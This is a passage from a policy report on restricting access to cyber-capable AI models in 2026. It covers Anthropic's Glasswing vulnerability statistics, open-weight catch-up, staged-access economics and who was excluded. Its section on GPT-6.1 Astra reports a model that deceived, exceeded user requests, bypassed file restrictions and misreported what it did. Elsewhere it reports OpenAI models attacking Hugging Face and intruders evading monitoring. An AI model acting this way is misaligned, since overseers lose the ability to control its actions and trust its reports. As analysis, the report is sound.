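| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

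Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so a smaller share of the rest may be valid. It counts a finding as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers do not plan to fix it. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review.

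Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, made a much-quoted count in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He calculated that, of the 26,153 open-source findings at the time, 10.5% had reached Anthropic's public ledger, 9.8% had reached a maintainer, and 0.8% (202 findings) were fixed. These figures don't show how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws remain open.

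The 0.8% figure is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings that same week, which would raise the share to 1.6%. Garrity treated the mismatch as a sign of careless record-keeping. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, examined the same gap in November, when the ledger marked 217 findings as fixed and the dashboard counted 629. The dashboard figure includes every patch that maintainers released, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. It is the better measure of repair, but even by that count, more than 98% of the candidates have no known patch.

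That percentage understates how often maintainers patched the findings they knew about, because nobody had told them about most of the candidates. They had patched about one in eight of the findings Anthropic had reported. In May, the share was similar for high- and critical-severity reports (75 out of 530), and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period. More patches followed, but new reports came in about as fast.

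### How serious the flaws were

Anthropic's headline numbers count high- and critical-severity flaws, so it matters who assigns the rating. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers therefore gave a high or critical rating to at most 56% of the flaws that Claude rated high or critical.

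The security firms that Anthropic hired reached a similar result. By May they had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, with Anthropic checking a few itself, and they agreed with the rating in 62.4% of cases. Maintainers may sometimes underrate flaws in their own software, but they know which parts an attacker can reach, and a model reading the code may fail to identify them.

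False or inflated vulnerability reports use up time that maintainers could spend on repairs. In May, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, received five findings that Mythos had supposedly confirmed. He spent hours checking them and was left with one low-severity flaw. In a later batch of 34 published reports, curl rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still waiting, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl's code is unusually well tested, so its results may not be typical.

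Cornelißen writes that in late October, curl began requiring reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be public, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can read those reports as soon as the maintainers can.

### Why repair limits a head start

Defenders with early access to a strong model can look for flaws before attackers have an equivalent one. But users are safer only once they install a patch, and until then someone else may find the same flaw.

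Other people also find these flaws. Garrity counted 18 findings in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. Some duplicates may not be independent discoveries, but if honest researchers can find the same flaws within months, attackers presumably can too. Releasing a patch also creates a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to identify the flaw, then target people who have not updated.

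Maintainers patched about 208 findings between early September and early November, roughly 100 a month. At that rate, they would need more than three years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. The estimate is crude because some of those reports are wrong or trivial and some patches go uncounted. Still, a faster bug finder would not shorten the queue. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they had too little capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

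Anthropic also reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That figure makes patching look much faster than it was, because it covers only the 75 serious flaws that maintainers had patched by then and leaves out the slower repairs still unfinished.

Organisations that own the code and employ people to fix it do far better. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, because most were repairing their own software and did not have to coordinate with volunteers. They used Opus 4.7, which was already public. Cornelißen, who runs a small scanning service, reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it found. He and his team check every finding and supply proof before a maintainer sees it, which limits how many flaws they can report.

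Early access therefore seems most valuable to a company like Mozilla, which can find a flaw, patch it and send the update to users by itself. It is much less useful to a volunteer project that receives hundreds of reports. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in June, when it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. By then, many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches.

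### Did attackers have a harder time?

More repairs should eventually reduce successful attacks, but nobody has yet shown that Glasswing had this effect. Software makers did disclose more flaws after Glasswing began. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity entries from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing is consistent with an effect from Glasswing, but also with the spread of other capable models, which the same organisations could use.

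In the first half of the year, attackers exploited few of the flaws found with AI help. VulnCheck confirmed attacks using 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. In an August interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year, even though disclosures had risen sharply. By November he had tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers had used two of them.

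Garrity concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the same numbers would appear if Glasswing had worked, since a flaw that defenders repair in time never shows up in attack statistics, or if attackers were busy with older flaws. The calm may not have lasted. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical disclosures in late October, which some called "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise.

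To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare Glasswing's members with similar organisations that did not have Mythos. Most other organisations are a poor match, because Anthropic chose the members for the importance of their software and many of them have large security teams. A fairer study might compare the April members with the roughly 150 that joined in June, over the weeks when only the first group had access. No such study seems to have appeared.

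Misuse is even harder to assess. Anthropic has published little about how often approved users break its rules or how many have lost access for it. Most of the evidence about benefits comes from Anthropic and its partners, who have an interest in the project's success, and the most persistent critic works for a company that sells vulnerability data. This makes the dashboard valuable, because Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in advance, and outsiders can later check that the details have not changed.

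### Did defenders need Mythos?

Within days of the April announcement, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested whether ordinary models could find the same flaws as Mythos. If they could, restricting Mythos kept little from attackers, and defenders outside Glasswing missed less than they feared. Fort, who wrote the paper, is the chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a rival system for finding vulnerabilities.

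Fort used a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos Preview's best results. The faulty function copies data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. Fort gave eight small or cheap models that function on its own, explained where its input came from, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. At least one of the eight, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is not open-weight, although people often describe them all as open models.

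Fort made the flaw much easier to find by picking out the few relevant lines from the about 7.5 million in FreeBSD's kernel and asking the models what was wrong with them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection, and Fort himself wrote that the test did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw unaided.

After a reader noticed that one model still reported the flaw in the repaired code, Fort ran six models on the repaired function three times each. They falsely reported the flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. A model that reports the flaw whether or not it is there would overwhelm maintainers with false reports. The models also did worse on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Only one recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and another classified the code as robust.

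Fort then gave the models much less help. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner he built that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, followed by several rounds in which a model tries to reject each finding. Six models were given the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, and they found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. Across the full kernel, the scanner produced hundreds of candidates. Fort's team reviewed the best 30 to 40 and reported several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The model use cost under $100 in total, while Anthropic's search that uncovered the OpenBSD flaw cost nearly $20,000.

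This is much stronger evidence than the eight-out-of-eight result, because the models found new bugs without anyone showing them where to look. But Fort had tuned the scanner's instructions to memory errors, the same kind of bug as the FreeBSD flaw, and he expected it to miss many complex logical bugs. The result also seems to vary between runs. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models, and both at first appeared to miss the flaw.

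Mythos had a clearer lead in turning flaws into attacks. Fort's models could suggest ways to exploit the FreeBSD bug, but none produced the method Mythos had used, and Fort did not test whether their suggestions worked. In Anthropic's later tests, Mythos 5.1 also led Opus 5 mainly in exploitation.

Attackers need that skill more than most defenders do. A maintainer has to know that a flaw is real and how to repair it, but seldom needs a complete attack. Restricting Mythos may therefore have withheld something valuable from attackers while harming excluded defenders less than the early publicity implied. Penetration testers are an exception, because their job is to attack systems. Mozilla also found far more flaws with Mythos, which is a reason not to dismiss the model's advantage in finding them.

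### Unauthorised users on announcement day

A few people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would have it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, citing a person familiar with the matter and documents Bloomberg had seen. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

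The group used an outside contractor's access, so it did not have to defeat the model's safeguards or break into Anthropic's main systems. One member worked for the contractor, which evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group combined that person's access with information from another company's data breach. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. It does not appear to have published its findings.

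The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, so the known harm is small. The duration of the access is more worrying. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the group could still use the model two weeks after the announcement. SiliconANGLE adds that its members avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. Monitoring for harmful requests may miss an intruder who makes none.

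David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 or so participating companies probably had access. He also speculated that if a random forum had got in, China must have done so already. No public evidence has confirmed unauthorised Chinese access, but Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists concern about it among the reported reasons for the June export order.

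Anthropic's later login rules guard against stolen passwords but would do less to stop a contractor with valid access from sharing it. The problem Lindner raised about numbers still affects any restricted programme, because admitting more defenders means trusting more employees and suppliers.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Even without leaks, a restricted-access programme would keep a capability from outsiders only until another developer released a model that had it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

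The first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 came slightly sooner. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, on three simulated company networks with defences such as live antivirus software. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and seven months after it announced Mythos Preview.

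The sample was small. On one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Models with quite different abilities could easily produce those results. Neither model completed the hardest network. The tests also measured how well a model breaks into a network, not how well it finds unknown flaws in source code, which is the main work of Glasswing.

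Broader estimates, however, agree fairly well. In July, AISI put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on offensive cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, it found that the gap had broadly held. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached 6 to 7 months using an index from the research group Epoch AI, with a different Chinese model, GLM-5.3, in the lead. The best current estimate is therefore about half a year. Closed rivals can catch up even faster. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in attack ability from both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same spring, but OpenAI can put safeguards on its model and cut off users.

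Nobody can restrict access to Kimi in this way, because it is an open-weight model. It refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers did not need to jailbreak or modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. That price is unlikely to deter a criminal group.

Restricting Mythos 5 now denies attackers much less than it did in June. Anthropic can keep defenders ahead only by restricting each stronger model, as it has with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Each restriction may be effective for only about six months. An approved team can use that time to repair its own code, but when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, more than 4,000 of the findings Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch.

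## When is restricted access better than general release or full withdrawal?

Restricted access works best when approved users can fix the weaknesses a model would expose and attackers cannot soon get the same capability elsewhere. If attackers already have an equivalent, general release is usually better. Keeping everyone out makes most sense when vetting users would not remove the danger. OpenAI kept everyone out of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of how the model itself behaved.

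### The case for general release

Restricting a model burdens its legitimate users, so a restriction is worthwhile only if it stops enough people from misusing the model. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, argued more broadly that the creator of a general-purpose tool cannot ensure that nobody does harm with it, any more than the developer of a web browser or word processor can. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk applications, such as those in healthcare and critical infrastructure, rather than model development. He also warned that if creators were liable for misuse, only big companies with legal teams could afford to make such tools.

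The comparison with a word processor is fair for most uses of a model. It is weaker for a hosted model that can write exploits, because the host can see the request and refuse it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argued that some capabilities would warrant targeted restrictions on who may use a model, what they may use it for, and which outputs they receive. A developer could accept much of Howard's argument and still block exploit writing.

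General release also reaches defenders who would never apply to an access programme. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that much of the code already in use was written before advanced AI tools existed and has never been checked with them. Large software companies can get into a vetted programme, but much old code belongs to organisations with no security team to apply.

GPT-6 Astra is the boldest recent example of general release, since OpenAI sold it to the public despite its Critical cybersecurity rating. Even so, OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). General release is therefore most persuasive when the developer holds back the model's most dangerous capability and hosts the model itself, so that it can still tighten access later.

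### The case for keeping everyone out

To restrict access safely, a developer has to judge correctly whether it can trust each organisation it admits, and that organisation's staff and suppliers. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on announcement day apparently did little harm. With a more dangerous model, one such group might cause a catastrophe that no amount of useful work by honest users would undo.

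Withholding a model from customers may not be enough either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named played a key role, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI learned of the attack only a week later. Better customer vetting could not have prevented this because the model had no customers. OpenAI has since deactivated it, which is a fuller withdrawal than ending public access while staff keep using a model.

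*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that avoiding research on offensive capabilities may leave defenders unprepared for adversaries who explore them independently. It recommends doing this research only in secure, well-governed environments. This is a good argument for restricted access over full withdrawal, provided that adversaries can develop the capability themselves.

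Developers also consider what their rivals do. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, citing the problem of one developer pausing while others continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

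OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report. On 28 September the company confirmed it would not release the model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the model did not always tell people which actions it had or had not taken.

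Bypassing restrictions is worse when a model also fails to report it. Suppose a company asks a model with both faults to repair a program, and the model lacks permission to change one file. It might bypass the restriction, finish the repair and report only that the program now works. The company would then have no reason to look for the resulting security problem.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. A model that gave up at every locked file would rarely cause trouble, but it would get little work done. OpenAI therefore had to decide how much overreach was acceptable, and it said GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly failed by that standard.

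OpenAI did not announce a restricted version of GPT-6.1 Astra for vetted users. Public accounts mention only internal testing, and no outside evaluator appears to have published results. The model's predecessor had more outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI may have shown GPT-6.1 Astra to evaluators privately, but other researchers cannot check the company's reasons for withholding it.

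A trusted access programme would have been a poor response to these faults. Vetting assesses whether a customer is likely to misuse a model, but a hospital with perfect credentials would still have received an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. Safety researchers are an exception, because they would have studied the faults instead of relying on the model.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He wanted deployment to slow while research into the risks continued. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, warned in the same collection that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may leave the cause in place. Outside researchers with supervised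 access to the rejected model could look for that cause.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. By 21 November, the company had published the system card for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

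This is uncomfortable because inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. But OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6, and the new model could still be much more honest than GPT-6.1. Published outside tests of GPT-6.1 would have helped settle this.

The benefit of withholding a model also depends on what people use in its place. Withholding the model did not make OpenAI's customers safe, because they still had GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute reported that same day that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

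### Giving defenders an advantage

Restricted access is easiest to defend when it gives protectors something that attackers lack. A 2025 framework calls this differential access, and it asks developers to consider whom a capability would help as well as who might misuse it. It describes three approaches:

| Approach | When it fits | How defenders get access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities, including those that open models already match | Open access, funding or active help with adoption | Attackers can use open resources too |
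| Manage Access | Medium- and some higher-risk capabilities | Identity checks and detailed controls for a wider group of defenders | Administration is complex and adoption may be slow |
| Deny by Default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as broad attack skills at the level of a nation state | Strict vetting and constant monitoring for a select few | Most defenders gain little directly |

A developer first assesses what the model can do now and what others might build with it. The developer then sets a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source libraries, and chooses defenders who can help meet it. Under the framework, the developer judges defenders on how critical they are and on their maturity, meaning their ability to use the model securely. More capable models generally call for more mature defenders.

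These two criteria can conflict. A small water company may be critical to its town but have nobody who can run a powerful model safely. A developer could pay a security firm to help the company instead of giving it the model, or a government could run the model and test the company's defences as a service. In the framework's most restrictive example, only the model's operator attacks the systems, with their owners' agreement, and the owners learn what needs fixing.

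The framework's principle is that defenders should benefit at every level of restriction, so even Deny by Default differs from full withdrawal. Without that benefit, defenders face an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use new capabilities while organisations cannot prepare for them.

Restrictions under the framework cannot fully stop adversaries, who may steal a model, build their own, or use an open model slightly behind the best. The framework's example schemes are not comprehensive, and it does not settle how developers should secure their own supply chains. It also depends on forecasting what a model will be able to do, which is difficult.

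### Restricting first and deciding later

Another reason to restrict a model is to learn more about it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage policy. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a trial in a controlled setting (a sandbox). After the trial, the regulator uses what it has learned to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

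Under the model's assumptions, the two-stage policy produces the best outcome, but a tax designed to make developers pay for the harm they cause to society does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each developer expects.

A trial is useful only for risks that can appear during it. Vetted testers could have noticed that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work, since any user might encounter that fault. Their ordinary use would reveal much less about misuse, because developers choose testers who are unlikely to misuse the model. To learn about that risk, the developer has to ask some testers to behave like attackers.

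### Gans's model of early access and liability

Defenders who get early access may not use it well. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) studies this problem using a model in which a bank and an attacker both search for unknown vulnerabilities in the bank's software. The bank repairs whatever it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach.

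Policy consists of a defensive window, during which the bank can search and the attacker is excluded, and liability, which determines how much of the harm from a breach the bank has to pay for. Liability gives the bank a reason to use the window. If the harm fell mainly on customers and the bank paid nothing, it might waste much of its head start.

Gans finds that partial liability can be better than making the bank pay for all the harm, even with a window. Full liability gives the bank the strongest reason to prevent harm, but an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws will hurry to find one first. This cancels some of the benefit of the bank's extra work, so the bank can spend more on additional defence than that defence saves in expected harm.

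A longer window reduces this problem, because the bank can do more of its work while the attacker still lacks access. The best level of liability therefore stays the same or rises as the window gets longer. In the main case Gans analyses, a long enough window makes full liability optimal.

However, the public loses the benefits of the model while it waits. If those benefits are large, it can be better to have a shorter window and make the bank liable for only part of the harm. Depending on the harms and benefits, the best combined policy can be to withhold the model, stage access to it or release it immediately.

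Gans also finds that when attackers and defenders both get better at searching for flaws, staged access becomes the best policy in more circumstances, but the window need not be longer. This is probably because going first matters more when an attacker can search quickly, while a bank with the same tools needs less time to fix its flaws.

These results depend on several assumptions, the most important being that the attacker can't use the model during the window. If the model leaks, the attacker can start hurrying before the window closes, which weakens the case for both a long window and strong liability.

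The model also assumes that finding a flaw leads to repairing it. That is reasonable for a bank with its own engineers, but volunteer maintainers in 2026 received reports much faster than they could write patches. Making them liable might lead some to abandon their projects, which would leave nobody to fix the flaws.

Gans's policy results also apply when the bank's initial exposure is small enough. They may not apply to an old system with hundreds of serious flaws, where an attacker could still find many flaws after a few months of repairs.

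Gans's two-player game leaves out the developer, which usually chooses when to release a model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) adds the AI company as a player. The company commits to a release policy that sets how much access the defender and the attacker have, and those two then respond to each other. The company's best policy has to balance the welfare of the whole system against its own economic interests. This game is closer to events in 2026, when Google, for example, made its own decision to hold Gemini 4 Argon back for 13 days.

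### An illustrative calculation

A simpler calculation, separate from Gans's model, shows how long a restriction might be worthwhile. All the numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars a month.

- V is the monthly benefit of general release, here 10.
- b is the monthly benefit of restricted access, here 4.
- H is the monthly harm that general release would cause at the start, here 30.
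- L is the share of that harm that leaks through the restriction, here 0.1.
- r is the monthly rate at which repairs reduce the harm, here 0.25.

After t months, repairs have reduced the monthly harm from general release to He^(−rt). The net monthly benefit is V − He^(−rt) for general release and b − LHe^(−rt) for restricted access. It is zero for full withholding, because nobody benefits from the model or misuses it.

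| Months since launch | General release | Restricted access | Full withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −4.2 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 9 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 0 |

Restricted access is best at first. General release becomes better than withholding after about 4.4 months, but it does not catch up with restricted access until about month 6. Ending the restriction at about 4.4 months, when release starts to do more good than harm, would therefore be too early.

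The best time to switch is when the harm that the restriction still prevents equals the benefit it costs:

(1 − L)He^(−rT) = V − b

Solving for T gives:

T = (1/r) ln[(1 − L)H/(V − b)]

The formula applies when V is greater than b and the logarithm is positive. If V is greater than b but the logarithm is zero or negative, there is no reason to restrict the model. With these numbers, T = (1/0.25) × ln(27/6), or about 6 months.

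If repairs are five times slower, with r at 0.05, the best restriction lasts about 30 months. The initial harm, H, has less effect on the length than the repair rate does, because H appears inside the logarithm. Doubling H extends the original restriction by only about 2.8 months, whereas halving the repair rate doubles its length.

In the autumn of 2026, maintainers were patching about 2% of the open reports from Anthropic's scans each month. At that rate (r = 0.02), T would be more than six years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since maintainers may fix the most dangerous flaws first and a single patch can remove much of the risk.

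The calculation also assumes that defenders repair flaws at the same rate under every option. But they may find fewer flaws if nobody has the model and more if everybody does. A developer that withholds a model completely and waits for the danger to fall may therefore find that it has barely fallen.

### What a rival's release changes

A rival's release can make a restriction stop being useful long before T. Suppose that in month 3 another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and the share of harm that gets past the first developer's restriction rises from 10% to 40%. The best time to end the restriction then moves from 6 months to about 4.4 months.

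An open-weight release would have a larger effect. If it raises the leaking share to 80% in month 3, the restriction prevents only about 2.8 units of harm a month but still withholds 6 units of benefit, so the developer should end the restriction immediately. But the public might gain less from the first developer's model once it has an alternative, which would be a reason to keep the restriction a little longer.

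The problem is greatest when repairs are slow. At the lower repair rate, defenders need a 30-month restriction, but open-weight models have recently been about half a year behind on cybersecurity. If a rival's weights appear in month 6, defenders lose the other 24 months. Restricting the first developer's model then does little to help, even though about three-quarters of the original danger remains.

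### Why the repair assumption suits software better than biology

Each software flaw that vetted users fix can make a later general release safer, because attackers can no longer exploit that flaw on updated machines. The process may still be slow because, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, owners of live systems have to test changes rigorously to avoid disrupting operations.

The assumption is weaker where new flaws keep appearing. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) distinguishes finite attack surfaces from growing ones. In a system built around a language model, attackers can exploit how the model interprets its input as well as ordinary bugs, and the model's behaviour varies with context. Defenders have to keep finding new attacks, fix them and check that earlier repairs still hold. If new weaknesses appear as fast as defenders repair old ones,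 the harm stops falling and waiting longer achieves little.

Biology is harder still. A researcher with early access to a model might develop a vaccine against one pathogen, but it would not protect people from others. Some defences, such as screening DNA orders, cover many threats, but they make misuse harder without removing people's vulnerability to disease. A realistic value of r may therefore be close to zero.

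With the same invented numbers but no repairs, restricted access produces a benefit of 1 a month indefinitely, while general release loses 20 a month, so the restriction has no natural end date. If the leaking share rises from 10% to 20%, restricted access loses 2 a month, and full withholding becomes the best option.

The same leak would be tolerable for software if defenders were repairing it at the original rate. Restricted access would produce a net loss for about seven weeks, then a net benefit as the repairs took effect. A biology programme with the same leak would have a net loss of 2 every month, however long the developer waited.

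## Who is left out, and who should decide?

The restricted programmes of 2026 shut out many people and organisations with good reasons to use the models, including the US agency for civilian cyber defence and most European banks. They also made some published results harder for other scientists to check. Developers and the US government chose the users, often without published criteria or a way to appeal. Neither is well placed to choose alone, because developers know little about foreign intelligence services and both have their own interests.

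### The US cyber agency waited two months

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps American banks, power companies and other essential services defend their networks. According to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, the agency had no access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, although more than 40 companies and organisations did. The NSA was also using the model, even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CISA's lack of access mattered beyond its own systems because security teams in critical industries look to it for warnings and advice on what to fix first.

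It is unclear who was responsible. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, and Axios could not say whether turmoil at CISA had slowed the agency's efforts to get access. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025.

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in early June, but the White House had not set clear parameters for using it, a US official said in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By July the agency was using Mythos to scan government code for flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

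### European banks and Mistral's alternative

On 21 April, sources said European banks could get Mythos within days or weeks, after checks that the rollout was secure (The Star, *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, 2026). That day, Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have the model, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain).

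A month later, the banks were still waiting for access. Anthropic had agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). A bank can learn from a briefing what kind of attack to expect, but not which lines of its own code are faulty.

In the last week of May, the European Central Bank summoned the banks it supervises to discuss the cyber risks of models like Mythos. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) points out that an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires banks to manage such risks but doesn't guarantee them the tools to do so. Talks between Brussels and Anthropic had meanwhile stalled, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*.

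Caution is a reasonable explanation for some of the delay. The European Central Bank directly supervises more than 100 large banks, and admitting them all in April would have roughly tripled the size of Glasswing. Unauthorised users had also already got in through a contractor's access. But caution does not explain why some countries got access first. Several US banks had the model by April, and Japan gained access while Europe was still excluded, according to Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic*. Disruption Banking's *Can Anthropic's Mythos Hack Europe's Banks?* reported that Washington was restricting the international rollout at the time. Anthropic may therefore not have had a free choice.

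The French developer Mistral saw an opportunity and was discussing a cybersecurity model it was developing with European banks, including BNP Paribas, the largest in the eurozone, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mistral had worked with banks on finding vulnerabilities before Mythos appeared, as The Paypers noted, so the project did not arise solely from the exclusion. BNP's IT chief, Marc Camus, played down the dependence on Anthropic, saying that "there are other models from other firms", in heise online's *European answer to Mythos*. Some European companies already had OpenAI's cybersecurity model.

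Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 after negotiations with Brussels, and the agency was testing the model by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts the wait at three months.

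### A refusal in Singapore and a missed test in London

At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. The *New York Times* first reported this, and Keegan relayed it in *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted the meeting, an unofficial dialogue of the kind that can lead to formal talks. US officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*.

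This exclusion is the easiest to defend. If the officials were right, granting access would have given an exploit-writing model to a government that US officials accuse of hacking American networks. The patches that came out of Glasswing also limited the harm to Chinese defenders, since anyone in China who runs Firefox or OpenBSD can install them, but software made and used only in China did not benefit.

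Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it first, although similar US organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among US companies. The Cabinet Office responded publicly that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

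When a developer leaves out a bank, it mostly harms the bank and its customers, but leaving out an experienced tester gives everyone else less reason to trust the safeguards.

### Researchers without an institution behind them

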